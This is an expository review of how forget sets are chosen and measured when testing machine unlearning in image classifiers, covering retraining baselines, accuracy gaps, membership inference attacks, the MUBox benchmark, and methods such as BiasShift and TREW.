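# How forget sets are chosen when testing unlearning in image classifiers

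## What an unlearning test needs: a forget set, a retrained model and a measure

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular training data from a model after training. In image classification, the model is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as cats and trucks, and the data to remove are some of the labelled pictures in its training set. Deleting the files leaves their effect in the network's weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusted. Training a new network from scratch on the remaining pictures avoids this problem, but takes about as much computation as the original training. Researchers therefore want methods that use less computation to alter the existing network's weights until it behaves as a retrained network would.

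The usual motive for unlearning is legal. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) cites the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people request the deletion of their data (the "right to be forgotten"), and *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) adds privacy laws in California, Canada and China. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) also gives licensing problems and errors found after training as reasons to delete data, and Kurmanji and colleagues list outdated, mislabelled and deliberately poisoned images.

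Nobody files deletion requests against the image collections that researchers share, so a benchmark has to invent them. A 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, imitated real requests fairly closely. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers took a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, supposed that some of the people pictured had asked for deletion, and had 1,121 teams compete to remove the influence of those people's photographs from the network. Most benchmarks use collections without any such users, and their designers pick the images to delete by a rule: every image of one class, some images of one class, a random draw from all classes, or the images that the model finds easiest or hardest. The choice of rule changes what correct unlearning looks like. A network retrained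 without any cats cannot label anything as a cat, whereas a network retrained without a fifth of the cats labels cats almost as well as before.

### Two sets, three models and a definition

The full training set, $D$, is divided into two parts. The forget set, $D_f$, contains the images whose influence should be removed, and the retained set, $D_r$, contains the rest. Running the training procedure $A$ on $D$ produces the original model, $A(D)$. Running the same procedure from scratch on $D_r$ alone produces the retrained model, $A(D_r)$, which is the standard for correct unlearning. An unlearning method $U$ uses the original model and both sets to produce the unlearned model, $U(A(D), D_f, D_r)$.

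Training involves chance: the starting weights are random, and so is the order in which the images arrive. Two retraining runs on the same images give two slightly different networks, so the target is a whole distribution of networks. Triantafillou and colleagues build their definition on this, borrowing its form from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation can reveal about its data. A method achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible weights,

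$$\Pr[A(D_r) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D), D_f, D_r) \in R] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[U(A(D), D_f, D_r) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D_r) \in R] + \delta$$

For any property a network might have, the probability that retraining produces a network with that property and the probability that unlearning does so may differ by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor is about 1.105. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the method is exact. Both inequalities are needed. Suppose a method tosses a coin and either retrains properly or returns the original model unchanged. This method removes nothing half the time but still satisfies the upper inequality with $\varepsilon = \ln 2$ and $\delta = 0$; the lower inequality rules it out.

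The definition fixes one training set and one forget set, so a method has a separate $\varepsilon$ for each forget set. A small $\varepsilon$ for a set of random images does not guarantee a small one for, say, a whole class.

No one knows how to calculate $\varepsilon$ for most practical methods on deep networks. Triantafillou and colleagues estimate it by trying to tell unlearned networks from retrained ones. They train many original and many retrained models, apply the unlearning method to each original, and record every resulting network's confidence in the correct label of one forget-set image. They then find the cut-off, or pair of cut-offs, that best separates the unlearned networks from the retrained ones. If the best rule misclassifies unlearned networks as retrained at rate $p$, and retrained networks as unlearned at rate $q$, the estimate for that image is the larger of $\ln\frac{1-\delta-p}{q}$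 and $\ln\frac{1-\delta-q}{p}$. With $\delta = 0$, a rule that errs 10% of the time in each direction gives $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, and a rule no better than a coin toss gives zero. Repeating this for every image takes many trained networks, so most benchmarks use measures that need less computation.

Kurmanji and colleagues recount two objections to using retraining as the standard. Thudi and colleagues proved that training on two datasets with no image in common can produce arbitrarily similar weights, so matching a retrained model's weights does not show that the deleted data left no trace. Goel and colleagues argued that retraining with different settings produces different networks, so a method may score lower for failing to match one particular retrained model. Both objections apply mainly to comparing weights, and the distance between weights is also a poor guide in practice. Li and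 colleagues found two methods at the same distance from the retrained model, one of which had preserved the network's accuracy while the other had badly damaged it. Comparing outputs is more informative but also incomplete. Dolgova and colleagues proved that two networks can give identical outputs while relying on different internal features, and that one more training step on the final layer can then make them disagree.

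### Accuracy and the gap to retraining

The measures that take the least compute are based on accuracy, the share of a set of images that a model classifies correctly. Forget accuracy is measured on the forget set, retained accuracy on the retained set, and test accuracy on images not used in training. Retained and test accuracy show whether the model is still useful. Forget accuracy is meant to show whether the unlearning worked, but it is easy to misread.

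Suppose a network has 5,000 photographs of cats in its training set, and the owner of 100 of them wants those removed. A model retrained without them still has 4,900 cat photographs to learn from, and it classifies 90 of the 100 deleted ones correctly because it can recognise most cats it was not trained on. One unlearning method produces a network that classifies 91 of the 100 correctly, and another produces a network that classifies none correctly. The first network is closer to the retrained model, even though its accuracy on the deleted photographs is higher. The second misclassifies 90 photographs that it should recognise, which no network trained without them would do.

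It has also failed as a privacy measure. A stranger who has the 100 photographs and sees the network recognise other cats but misclassify all of these has good reason to think that somebody deleted them. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) call this the "Streisand effect", where an attempt to hide a sample makes it more noticeable. For privacy, Kurmanji and colleagues therefore want the error on the forget set to be only as high as the retrained model's. For removing biases, where the old labels reflect unwanted behaviour, they want the highest possible error. Benchmarks that simulate deletion requests test the privacy case, so their target is the retrained model's score, whether high or low.

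The gap to retraining is the unlearned model's score on a given measure minus the retrained model's, and is ideally zero. In the example, the gaps in forget accuracy are +1 and −90 percentage points. A positive gap means that the network still does better on the forget set than a retrained one would, and a negative gap means over-forgetting. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) uses the absolute size of this gap as its main measure of unlearning. In *Deep Unlearn*, Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) instead divide the unlearned model's accuracy by the retrained model's and record how far the ratio is from one. This works for the random forget sets in their benchmark, but the ratio is undefined when the retrained model scores zero, as it does when a whole class is removed. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) combine three gaps into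 a "tug-of-war" score. They express the absolute gaps on the forget, retained and test sets as fractions, subtract each from one and multiply the results, so a perfect match on all three gives 1.

Papers use the term "unlearning accuracy" in two ways. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses it to mean forget accuracy, while other papers use it to mean 100 minus forget accuracy. A model that classifies 90% of the forget set correctly therefore has an unlearning accuracy of 90 under the first definition and 10 under the second.

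### Membership inference attacks

Accuracy measures only whether the top answer is right. A network may label a deleted photograph correctly, as the retrained model does, but with the unusually high confidence that training images tend to receive. A membership inference attack tests for such traces by guessing, from a model's outputs, whether an image was in the training data.

The simple kind of attack applies one rule to all images. In the version by Kurmanji and colleagues, the tester takes equal numbers of forget-set and test images, trains a small classifier on half of them to tell the two sets apart by the unlearned model's outputs, and tests it on the other half. Accuracy near 50% means the attack found no difference. Other versions learn the rule from retained and test images, then measure the share of the forget set that it labels as never used in training. A score of 100% is not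 necessarily right, because the rule labels some images that were never used in training as training images. *Representation Unlearning* (2026) therefore treats the score closest to the retrained model's as the target for random forget sets.

Per-example attacks use a separate rule for each image. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) adapted one such attack, LiRA, to unlearning and called it U-LiRA. For a given image, they collect many networks that trained on it and then unlearned it, and many that never trained on it. They record each network's confidence in the correct label, fit one bell curve to each group, and check which curve better explains the confidence of the network under attack. A picture of an ordinary dog and a picture of a very odd one are therefore each judged against their own pair of curves.

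The per-example attack is much stronger than the simple one. Hayes and colleagues trained 256 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, and unlearned 40 forget sets from each network, with every set made up of 200 images from one class. Before unlearning, both kinds of attack were right more than 78% of the time. After the two best unlearning methods had run, the simple attack's accuracy fell below 55%, which looks like near-complete success, but the per-example attack's advantage over chance was two to three times as large. Both attacks ranked the methods in a similar order, so the simple attack, which takes less compute, may be good enough for comparing methods even where it overstates how well they all work.

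A weak attack can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with unlearning. Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026), in *SUPREME*, removed whole identities from a face recognition network and found that every method's attack score was within 0.05 of the retrained model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the same runs, the gaps in forget accuracy ranged from zero to 89 percentage points. Sun and Wei (2026), in *SMI*, argue that even a genuine failure to detect membership does not imply forgetting, because unlearned images occupy different positions in a network's internal representation from images it was never trained on. A good method should reduce an attack to chance level, but this result is only weak evidence that a method is good.

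### The do-nothing baseline

A method's final gap to the retrained model is meaningful only in comparison with the gap before unlearning. The do-nothing baseline measures that starting gap by evaluating the original model, unchanged, as if it were the unlearned model. If the original model classifies 100% of the forget set correctly and the retrained model 90%, the starting gap is ten percentage points, and a method that ends up nine points above the retrained model has closed a tenth of it. If the retrained model scores 99%, the starting gap is one point, and any method that barely changes the network will appear to succeed.

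Composite scores can hide this. In the case with ten points to unlearn, if the original and retrained models have equal accuracy on the retained and test sets, the original model gets a tug-of-war score of 0.9 out of 1 without any unlearning.

Dolgova and colleagues removed 20% of the training images of CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, and measured how much each unlearned network lacked the features that retrained networks use on pictures of flowers. Eight unlearning methods scored between 0.050 and 0.160, where zero is ideal. The original model, with no unlearning applied, scored 0.049, better than all eight. A reader who saw only the best method's 0.050 would have thought it a good result. The original model had not necessarily forgotten anything, because the score measures only missing features on unrelated pictures.

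The size of the baseline gap depends on the forget set. Zhao and colleagues note that if the network would make much the same predictions on the images without training on them, the original model already resembles the retrained one, and unlearning is trivial or unnecessary. The gap is wide when the network has memorised the images, meaning that it classifies them correctly only because it trained on them.

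### The main families of unlearning methods

Most of the methods below briefly continue training the original model with a different goal. Training normally lowers the loss, a number that is small when the network gives high probability to the correct label.

Fine-tuning continues training on the retained set alone, in the hope that the forget set's effect fades as the weights change. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training step to raise the loss on the forget set, which *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) describes as forcing misclassification. Used alone, gradient ascent tends to badly damage the rest of the network, so a variant called NegGrad+ simultaneously lowers the loss on the retained set.

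Relabelling methods give forget-set images wrong labels and train the model on them. The basic version draws the labels at random. SalUn, short for saliency unlearning, does the same but largely limits the changes to the weights that matter most for the forget set.

Teacher-student methods train a copy of the network (the student) to match or depart from the outputs of another network (the teacher). SCRUB, by Kurmanji and colleagues, uses the original model as the teacher and alternates between pulling the student's outputs towards the teacher's on retained images and pushing them away on forget-set images. This can raise the forget-set error too far, so an optional last step returns to the saved version whose forget-set error is closest to the error on comparable images held out from training. In Bad Teacher, the student imitates the original model on retained images and a randomly initialised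 network on the forget set.

Parameter dampening changes the weights directly. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that *Interference-Aware Multi-Task Unlearning* (2026) describes as "strongly associated with the forget data". Boundary methods change the borders between classes. *Targeted Unlearning Using Perturbed Sign Gradient Methods With Applications On Medical Images* (2025) describes a version that alters each forget-set image just enough to cross into a neighbouring class, then fine-tunes the network to give the image that class's label. This is similar to relabelling, except that the wrong label comes from a nearby class instead of being chosen at random.

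Speed is part of the test for all unlearning methods, because retraining would otherwise always score best. The NeurIPS organisers stopped any method that took more than about a fifth of the time retraining takes.

### MUBox and its five forget sets

MUBox is the most useful benchmark so far for comparing forget sets, because it tests largely the same methods on the same network under every rule. Its main results use CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplanes, birds and cats. The dataset is split into 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class, and 10,000 test images. The network is a ResNet-18, a common design with 18 layers, and the original model reaches 93.24% test accuracy.

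Li and colleagues compare 23 methods. Two of them, retraining and SISA, count as exact. SISA splits the training set among several smaller networks, so a deletion requires retraining only the affected ones. The other 21 methods are approximate and include SCRUB, Bad Teacher, SalUn, SSD and two boundary methods. Two of the approximate methods, UNSIR and GKT, can forget only whole classes. SISA, Fisher forgetting and NTK start from different and less accurate original models, so their results can't be compared directly with the rest.

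The benchmark reports raw accuracy on the retained and test data. It gives forget accuracy as a percentage for the original and retrained models, and as a signed gap to retraining for most of the others. Readers can calculate the do-nothing baseline, which is the original model's gap to retraining, from the two percentages. The benchmark also runs five simple membership attacks, each on a different aspect of the outputs, and reports the share of the forget set that each attack labels as unseen.

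Two features of MUBox's design make small differences in its scores hard to interpret. First, it kept the settings from each method's original paper, whereas Cadet and colleagues tried 300 configurations per method, so a poor score in MUBox may reflect settings that do not suit the task. Second, according to Andreou and colleagues, the framework does not support repeated runs with different random seeds. In their own ten-seed runs, the standard deviation of the gap in forget accuracy reached 38 percentage points for random forget sets of at most 18 faces. Results for forget sets of 1,000 images should vary much less, but a difference of a point or two from a single run is still weak evidence.

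The table lists five of the benchmark's six scenarios. The last two in the table choose images by the network's loss on them, and their names, "worst-case" and "best-case", reflect which images were expected to be harder to unlearn. The sixth scenario removes deliberately poisoned images to repair a corrupted network rather than to fulfil a deletion request.

| Scenario | Name used by Li and colleagues | Forget set on CIFAR-10 | Images | Share of training set |
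| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole-class forgetting | Class-wise forgetting | Every training image of class 0 (airplanes) | 5,000 | 10% |
| Partial-class forgetting | Forgetting from one class | A random 20% of the training images of class 0 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Random-subset forgetting | Forgetting from all classes | A random draw from all ten classes | 1,000 | 2% |
| Low-loss selection | Worst-case forgetting | The images on which the original model has its lowest loss | 1,000 | 2% |
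| High-loss selection | Best-case forgetting | The images on which the original model has its highest loss | 1,000 | 2% |

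## Forgetting a whole class

In whole-class forgetting, the forget set contains every training image with a particular label. MUBox removes all 5,000 airplanes from CIFAR-10, which leaves a retained set of 45,000 images in nine classes. The same rule works for several classes at once. If $C_f$ is the set of classes to remove, and each training example pairs an image $x$ with a label $y$, then

$$D_f = \{(x, y) \in D : y \in C_f\}$$

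and the retained set contains all images of the other classes. Lee, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Erase at the Core*, call the version with several classes "multi-class forgetting", and remove 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

Whether a forget set is a whole class depends on the labels the network uses. In *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) removed all the rockets from CIFAR-100, where "rocket" has its own label. A network retrained without them classified none of the rockets correctly. They also removed the rockets from a version of the dataset with only 20 broad labels, where rockets share a label with other vehicles. The network retrained on that version gave 10.7% of the rockets the right label, because it could still learn the label from the other vehicles.

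### Origin and popularity

Whole-class forgetting dates from the first attempts at unlearning in deep networks. Golatkar and colleagues introduce the problem with a thought experiment in which handwriting recognisers have dropped the label 9, so every picture of a 9 now gets a random label from 0 to 8. They ask whether this is enough, since a network could still contain information about 9s that doesn't show in its outputs.

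The paper's main experiments removed either all the images in class 5, which was picked at random, or 100 of them. In CIFAR-10, class 5 is dogs. In the second dataset, which has photographs of ten celebrities, it is one person with about 400 training images. The paper also mentions removing several classes together, such as all odd digits.

Li and colleagues, who surveyed 49 papers from 2019 to 2024, call whole-class forgetting the most popular scenario in unlearning research. Much of its appeal is that it is convenient. Gao, Unal and colleagues chose it for *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) because class labels make it easier to judge unlearning by accuracy. Researchers already know that a model retrained without the class will have zero accuracy on it, whereas for a random forget set they need a full training run to find the target accuracy. The forget set is also easy to reproduce, since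 a class label specifies it completely. Foster and colleagues, for example, removed the same classes as an earlier paper by Chundawat and colleagues.

Forgetting a whole class also has the advantage of producing a large effect. In MUBox, the original model classifies 100% of the training airplanes correctly, and the model retrained without them classifies 0% correctly. An unchanged model is therefore 100 percentage points away from the retrained one, so a method that barely changes the network cannot pass the test by accident.

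### How a retrained model handles the missing class

A network retrained without a class practically never gives an image that class's label. The reason lies in how training adjusts the network's outputs. A classifier computes a score $z_k$ for each class $k$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_k$ that add up to 1. The usual loss $L$ is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label $y$, and its slope with respect to $z_k$ is

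$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \begin{cases} p_k - 1 & \text{if } y = k \\ p_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training adjusts each score to lower the loss, so images of class $k$ raise $z_k$ and all other images lower it. If the retained set has no images of class $k$, nothing raises $z_k$, and the network learns to give the class a very low probability for every image.

The network still assigns a label to each picture of the missing class, usually that of a similar class. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without automobiles and found that it classified most automobiles as trucks. They then fitted a simple classifier to recognise trucks from the network's truck score alone, and applied it to test pictures of automobiles. It labelled 90.1% of them as trucks, averaged over three retrained networks. The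 same procedure labelled 74.6% of handwritten 8s as 3s, and 74.9% of the beavers in CIFAR-100 as shrews. They also left out each CIFAR-10 class in turn, and each time the retrained network assigned the missing class's images mainly to a few similar classes.

One might expect to get the same behaviour from the original model by deleting the missing class, $f$, from its output and scaling up the other probabilities until they add up to 1 again:

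$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{1 - p_f} \quad \text{for every class } k \text{ except } f$$

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that the retrained model gives pictures of automobiles a much higher truck score than this formula predicts. The original model's truck score is low on these pictures because it had to learn to tell automobiles from trucks, which the retrained model never had to do.

Correct unlearning therefore requires more than a forget accuracy of zero, because the wrong answers should also be those a retrained model would give. Foster and colleagues repeat an example from Chundawat and colleagues, in which a network labels a Boeing aircraft as a mushroom. A network that can recognise other aircraft would not normally do this, so the error is another case of the Streisand effect. The random labels given to 9s in the thought experiment would look suspicious for the same reason. Some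 methods reach zero forget accuracy by changing little more than the output layer, which leaves much of what the network learned about the class intact.

### Why test accuracy falls

In MUBox, the original model has a test accuracy of 93.24% and the retrained model 84.15%. This looks like serious damage, but the test set still contains 1,000 airplanes, and the retrained model gets all of them wrong. For a test set with $K$ classes of equal size, of which $m$ are missing from training,

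$$\text{accuracy on all classes} = \left(1 - \frac{m}{K}\right) \times \text{accuracy on the remaining classes}$$

With one of ten classes missing, the factor is 0.9. The retrained model's 8,415 correct answers all come from the 9,000 images in the other nine classes, so its accuracy on those is 93.5%. MUBox does not report the original model's accuracy on these nine classes alone, but it was between 92.7% and 93.8% if that model classified between 88% and 98% of the test airplanes correctly. The retrained model is therefore about as accurate as the original on the nine remaining classes.

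The formula also means that a model that never answers "airplane" cannot score above 90% on this test set, so any unlearned model that scores higher must still recognise some airplanes. One MUBox method, ℓ1-sparsity, produced a network with a test accuracy of 91.78%, higher than the retrained model's, but the network still classified 97% of the training airplanes correctly. When a whole class is forgotten, the target for overall test accuracy is therefore the retrained model's lower figure.

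Reporting accuracy separately for the removed and remaining classes avoids the confusion. Gao and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both do this, and the table gives their test accuracies. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The retrained models scored zero on the removed classes in every row, so the do-nothing gap on those classes equals the original model's accuracy.

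| Dataset | Classes removed | Original model, removed classes (%) | Original model, remaining classes (%) | Retrained model, remaining classes (%) | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 of 10 | 93.98 | 93.98 | 94.74 | Gao and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 of 10 | 93.94 | 94.00 | 95.37 | Gao and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 of 100 | 74.40 | 74.61 | 76.01 | Gao and colleagues |
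| CIFAR-100 | 10 of 100 | 75.88 | 74.47 | 76.50 | Gao and colleagues |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1 of 200 | 58.80 | 65.27 | 66.52 | Gao and colleagues |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20 of 200 | 66.02 | 65.15 | 66.38 | Gao and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 100 of 1,000 | 76.10 | 76.47 | 77.62 | Lee and colleagues |

The do-nothing gaps are smaller than MUBox's 100 points because they are measured on test images, which the original model does not classify perfectly. Using test images makes sense because a network that has lost a class should fail to recognise both new pictures of it and the ones it trained on.

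The retrained models do slightly better than the originals on the remaining classes, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Having fewer labels to confuse should help a little, but removing one class in a hundred can hardly explain a gain of 1.4 points. Differences between training runs probably matter too. Foster and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 3.4 points when they retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 without rockets, and by almost exactly the same amount without mushrooms. Since the fall hardly depends on which class is missing, it probably comes from the training procedure. Small gaps in retained accuracy are therefore weak evidence about an unlearning method.

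### Which deletion requests look like this

Whole-class forgetting fits two kinds of request. The owner of a network may no longer want it to recognise some type of object, or someone may want a person deleted from a face recogniser that has one class for each person. Foster and colleagues tested the second kind on a network that recognises 105 celebrities, removing one person at a time. *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) removes one of 200 people, each with more than 500 photographs. Several methods with access to the other people's photographs easily matched the retrained model.

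Most requests to delete personal data do not cover a whole class. *Towards Machine Unlearning Benchmarks* (2023) raises this objection and warns that results from class unlearning "might not generalize to real-world scenarios". It proposes two face datasets, MUFAC and MUCAC, in which the network estimates age or recognises facial attributes, so no class belongs to a single person. In *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (2026), a request likewise covers all of one person's photographs, while the labels are age groups or attributes. MUFAC's pictures come from family albums and can show the same person at very different ages. Deleting someone may therefore remove a few images from each of several age groups, and the retrained network can still recognise every group.

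Even in face recognition, removing a person is not always the same problem as removing a class. Biometric verification systems compare a new photograph with a stored template and accept it if the two are similar enough, rather than choosing from a fixed list of people.

The main reply is that removing a concept is a legitimate goal in its own right. Gao and colleagues list removing classes from a classifier among the uses of unlearning outside privacy, and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues treat class unlearning as a separate problem from deleting individual images. The goal also affects the choice of measure. Gao and colleagues consider membership inference attacks irrelevant to class forgetting, because these attacks test whether a particular picture was in the training data, which is a question about privacy. They want to know whether anyone can recover the network's ability to recognise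 the class.

This reply justifies the test, but not every conclusion researchers draw from it. Lee and colleagues, for example, begin with the European right to have personal data erased, then test the removal of ImageNet classes. Passing that test is good evidence that a method can remove categories, but much weaker evidence that it can delete one person's scattered photographs.

Retraining is also a debatable standard for removing a concept. Someone who removes the class "automobile" may want the network to give no label to a picture of a car, but a network retrained without that class will usually label it "truck".

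### Which class, and how many

Many papers test a single class, often the first on the list. MUBox uses class 0 by default. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) describes choosing a class at random, but its experiments also use class 0. That paper keeps the size of the forget set constant and replaces 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the class's images with random images from the rest of the training set. It calls forgetting the whole class the easy case and forgetting only random images the hard one. Keeping the size constant separates the effect of the selection rule from the effect of size. MUBox's comparisons mix the two because its whole-class forget set is five times as large as its other four.

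Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues average their main CIFAR-10 results over all ten classes. The original model's test accuracy on the forgotten class averages 94.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, so even the gap left by doing no unlearning depends noticeably on the class. For CIFAR-100, they use ten classes that they describe as randomly selected, but these are the first ten in alphabetical order, from "apple" to "bottle". Their ten Tiny-ImageNet classes are all animals, mostly amphibians, reptiles and arachnids. Averages over these classes may not apply to the rest of each dataset.

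The choice of class can strongly affect how well forgetting lasts. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) unlearned each CIFAR-10 class in turn from a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and then tried to make the network recognise the class again. After unlearning by gradient ascent, test accuracy on the forgotten class was at most 5.3% for every class. After the paper's relearning attack, it was 1.7% for deer and 99.5% for both ships and trucks. Accuracy for airplanes, the usual class 0, was 49.1%, so testing only class 0 would have missed both extremes.

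Each of these figures comes from a single unlearned network, so some of the spread may be due to chance. The result for deer looks more reliable, because accuracy on deer stayed below 2% under two relearning attacks, both after gradient ascent and after fine-tuning.

The number of classes also matters, because a method that forgets one class completely may fail to forget several. Gao and colleagues tested a method that removes a class by projecting its directions out of the network's internal features. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the forgotten images was zero when they removed one class but 57% when they removed three. On CIFAR-100, it rose from zero for one class to 56% for ten.

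When a forget set covers several classes, the combination also matters. If it includes both automobiles and trucks, a network retrained without them can't label automobiles as trucks, so it labels them as a less similar class. Lee and colleagues account for this by testing both random groups of ImageNet classes and groups chosen for their similarity to another dataset.

Finally, requests to forget classes may arrive one at a time. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues compared removing classes together with removing them one after another on CIFAR-100, using their own method, which trains the network to assign forgotten images to similar classes. After they removed five classes at once, accuracy on the remaining classes was 76.95%, almost the same as the original model's 77.10%. Removing classes one after another reduced it to 74.11% after five and 72.62% after ten. They suggest that small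 errors accumulate because each new removal changes internal features that the earlier ones also depended on.

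## Passing the whole-class test without losing the class

Most whole-class tests check only that accuracy falls to zero on the forgotten class and stays high on the others. A method can reach both targets by changing only the output layer, so a network that passes may still contain most of what it learned about the class.

How much this matters depends on what access a person has to the network. Someone with a copy of the weights can repair or replace the output layer to use the hidden information, but someone who can only submit pictures and read the resulting labels may have no way to use it.

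### BiasShift: forgetting a class by changing one number

A classifier such as ResNet-18 works in two stages. The earlier layers turn an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, called its features. The output layer then computes a score for each class $k$:

$$z_k(x) = w_k^{\top}\phi(x) + b_k$$

Here $w_k$ is a list of weights, one for each feature, and $b_k$ is the bias, a number the network adds to the score of class $k$ for every image. The network labels each image with the class that has the highest score.

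Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, built a method called BiasShift to show how little of a network has to change for it to pass the test. To forget class $c$, BiasShift subtracts a constant $\beta$ from that class's bias:

$$b_c \leftarrow b_c - \beta$$

Everything else stays the same. The class's score falls by $\beta$ for every image. With $\beta = 15$, its probability relative to any other class falls by a factor of $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million, so in practice the network never predicts it.

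On CIFAR-10, this reduced test accuracy on the forgotten class from 93.20% to zero. Accuracy on the other nine classes rose from 95.53% to 96.14%, because some of their images had previously been labeled as the forgotten class. A retrained model scored zero on the forgotten class and 95.67% on the others. Retraining took 1,972 seconds, while BiasShift took 0.018 seconds once the model was in memory. Zheng and colleagues also removed three classes at once and repeated both tests on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. In every test, accuracy was zero on the forgotten classes and within 1.4 percentage points of the retrained model's on the rest. On both CIFAR datasets, BiasShift had higher accuracy on the retained classes than any of the seven established methods in the comparison.

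BiasShift shows that the argument is sound. The features are identical to the original model's, and anyone with the weights can restore the class by adding 15 to one number.

### Why training without a class also lowers its bias

Images of other classes push down the score of a missing class $c$, with a slope equal to its probability $p_c$. The bias adds directly to the score and so has the same slope. Each training step at learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes it as follows:

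$$b_c \leftarrow b_c - \eta\,p_c$$

Since $p_c$ is always positive, the bias can only fall. Zheng and colleagues found lower biases for the missing classes both in networks retrained without them and in networks fine-tuned on the retained set. They argue that existing unlearning methods may rely heavily on this effect.

The size of the effect makes that doubtful for retraining. Each network's published score is $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the difference between the average bias of the forgotten classes and that of the retained ones. When one CIFAR-10 class is missing, the scores imply a $d$ of about 0.16 for the retrained model and about 15 for BiasShift. A difference of 0.16 would change very few labels. The downward push also fades as the network learns to give the class a low probability. Most of the fall in the missing class's output score must therefore come from the weights and features.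 In a ResNet-18, features are never negative, so each of these training steps also pushes the missing class's weights down.

Anyone who reads the weights can also see which class the owner removed, because its bias is 15 below the others. Zheng and colleagues propose two methods that avoid this. One adds a penalty to the loss whenever the forgotten class's bias falls below a set floor. The other trains briefly on the forget set while reversing the usual update to the forgotten class's bias, then repairs the network on the retained set. Both brought forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero, but they keep the features frozen, so they remove no more of the class from the earlier layers than BiasShift does. The second method leaves a bias difference of about 0.03, much like the original model's, so it does not match the retrained model on this measure either.

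### The class membership inference attack

A network's wrong answers can also reveal incomplete unlearning. In networks retrained without automobiles, a truck detector that used only the truck score accepted 90.10% of automobiles. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues built a test on this result, called the class membership inference attack. The tester first fits such a detector for every remaining class on a few retrained networks, using only test images of the remaining classes. The tester then finds the class whose detector accepts the largest share of the forgotten class, here trucks, fits a detector for that class to the unlearned network's scores, and measures the share of automobiles it accepts.

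The closer this share is to 90.10%, the better the unlearned network imitates a retrained one. It was 76.65% after fine-tuning, 35.18% after training on random labels, 9.74% after SCRUB and 6.51% after SalUn. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also averaged results over all ten CIFAR-10 classes. In those averages, all four methods had zero forget accuracy, so the usual test could not distinguish them. The average share was 95.27% for the retrained models, 10.24% for SCRUB and 9.62% for SalUn.

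SalUn probably scores so low because its random labels spread automobiles across all the other classes. SCRUB pushes the outputs for automobiles away from the original model's, but in no particular direction. Neither method specifically trains the network to classify automobiles as trucks.

The attack tests whether the network ever trained on the class. Despite its name, it does not test whether a particular image was in the training data, as attacks on random forget sets do. A version that uses only test images from the remaining classes and a single retrained network also works, so an attacker does not need the original training images. However, the attack examines only one score, and its designers call it heuristic. A network could pass and still differ from a retrained one in many other ways.

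### TREW: training the network to make the right mistakes

The remedy that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues propose is tilted reweighting, or TREW. It starts from $p'_k$, the original model's probabilities with the forgotten class $f$ deleted and the rest scaled up. Because these are too low for similar classes, TREW shifts probability towards them:

$$q_k = \frac{p'_k\,e^{\beta s_k}}{\sum_{j \ne f} p'_j\,e^{\beta s_j}} \quad \text{for } k \ne f, \qquad q_f = 0$$

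The similarity $s_k$ is the cosine of the angle between the output-layer weights of class $k$ and those of the forgotten class. The number $\beta$, unrelated to the constant in BiasShift, sets the strength of the tilt and is 10 in all the main comparisons. With $\beta = 0$, $q_k$ equals $p'_k$.

Suppose that deleting "automobile" leaves probabilities of 0.5 each for truck and ship, and that their similarities to it are 0.2 and 0. The tilt multiplies the truck's share by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 0.88. The formula also has a theoretical justification, because of all the distributions with a given average similarity to the forgotten class, $q$ is the closest to the original model's output in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

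The network then trains on both sets at once, with true labels $y$ for retained images and $q$ as the target for forget-set images:

$$\sum_{(x,y) \in D_r} -\log p_y(x) \;+\; \sum_{x \in D_f} \Big(-\sum_k q_k(x) \log p_k(x)\Big)$$

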